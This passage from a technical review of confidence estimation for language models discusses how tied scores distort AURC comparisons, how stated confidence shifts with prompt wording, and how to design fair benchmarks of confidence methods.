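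Suppose six of ten answers are right. If all ten have the same score, the only known points on the curve are an accuracy of 0.6 with no answers rejected and an accuracy of 1 with all of them rejected. Now suppose five answers score 0.95, four of them right, and the other five score 0.85, two of them right. Rejecting the lower-scoring five raises accuracy to 0.8, which adds a point in the middle of the curve.

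| Scores | Linear | Stepwise | Ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tied | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two groups of five | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Linear interpolation gives both sets of scores an area of 0.80, even though the first set contains no information. The stepwise rule gives them different areas, but it is slightly strict because a user could reject part of a tied group at random. Kim and Kang average over random orderings of tied answers when they compute AURC.

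Merdjanovska and colleagues applied both kinds of interpolation to five methods on four classification tasks. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Linear | Stepwise | Share of scores at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Top-2 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
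| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement drops from first place to last. Its lead under linear interpolation came from ties, and giving every answer the same score would have done even better. Random scores had a stepwise area of 0.652, about the model's accuracy, so a constant score would have had a linear area of about (0.652 + 1)/2 = 0.83.

The other measures support the stepwise result. Agreement had the lowest AUROC (0.573) and the highest ECE (0.296) of the five methods. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it again fell from first to last, this time among four methods. But the tasks had two to ten possible labels and only four samples per question, so the result may not apply to open-ended questions or to more samples per question.

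Ties also limit where a user can set the threshold for rejecting answers. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen's answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but the next available threshold meant rejecting 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced this problem by using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. If the model writes 95 but gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, the score becomes 10 × 8.8 + 5 = 93. With this method, rejecting 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98%. The method takes no extra calls but requires token probabilities.

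Ties at the top of the scale are also hard to correct afterwards, because temperature scaling leaves a score of 1 unchanged. This may explain why Tian and colleagues found that temperature scaling on SciQ cut the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo's single stated probability by almost two-thirds, but lowered the ECE of the sampled share only from 0.256 to 0.180. Wrong answers that appeared in all ten samples would have kept a confidence of 1.

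### Small changes in wording

A good confidence score should stay about the same when someone rewords the prompt or writes the same answer differently, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes. Calibration and AUROC don't test this. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this by simulating a confidence score that equals the chance of getting each question right, whatever the answer given. The score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it was identical for right and wrong answers to the same question.

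Xia and colleagues tested five methods on nine models, including stated confidence, P(True) and token probability. P(True) had the highest AUROC but varied with the prompt, and stated confidence varied even more. On one question, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven prompts. The comparison was somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because its prompts changed the rating scale or replaced numbers with phrases, while the prompts for the other methods only reworded the instruction to answer.

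Stated confidence changed little when the same answer was worded differently, partly because it changed little even between different answers. Asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, a Mistral model stated confidence between 0.85 and 0.95 for genres as different as drama and reggae. Only P(True) and token probability distinguished between different answers better than random scores did. The study didn't test agreement, so it doesn't show whether agreement is more reliable when the wording changes.

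Kim and Kang found that the wording of an answer can affect a model's confidence more than whether the answer is right. They gave models an answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted wordings of each answer, and models gave the main one 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative. Across all the datasets, models gave the main wording 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer. When the right answer on TriviaQA was in its alternative wording, models were slightly more confident in the wrong answer. A study that takes its answers from an answer key can therefore get different results from one that uses the model's own wording.

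### What should a fair test hold fixed?

A fair test should choose one target answer per question and have every method score that answer, in the same wording. All the signals then have the same accuracy, so differences in ECE can't come from different answers. The target should come from a separate run, so that its share of the self-consistency samples isn't inflated. Top-K normally scores its own first guess, and its list may not include the target, so the test should also report how often the target is missing.

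Each method should also get the same number of calls. If agreement is computed from eight responses, stated confidence should be averaged over eight, and a hybrid should use no more than eight in total. Matching token counts is also worthwhile for reasoning models, since a long chain of thought can use far more tokens than a short request for a rating.

Methods that use token probabilities should be compared separately from methods that use only text. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's DINCO had a higher AUROC than agreement when it could use token probabilities and a lower one when it couldn't. Ranking both kinds of methods together would mislead anyone whose model returns only text.

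Tied scores need to be handled the same way for every method, either by stepwise interpolation or by random ordering, and the test should report how many distinct scores each method produced. Otherwise, a method can move several places in the ranking because of how the software draws a curve.

Studies should report calibration and discrimination separately. Reporting calibration before and after fitting the same kind of correction to each signal on the same labeled questions helps show how much of the error is easy to fix. Kim and Kang also recommend publishing the full prompts and naming a better signal only when the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. By that standard, Ding's comparison on 50 questions would not identify a better signal.
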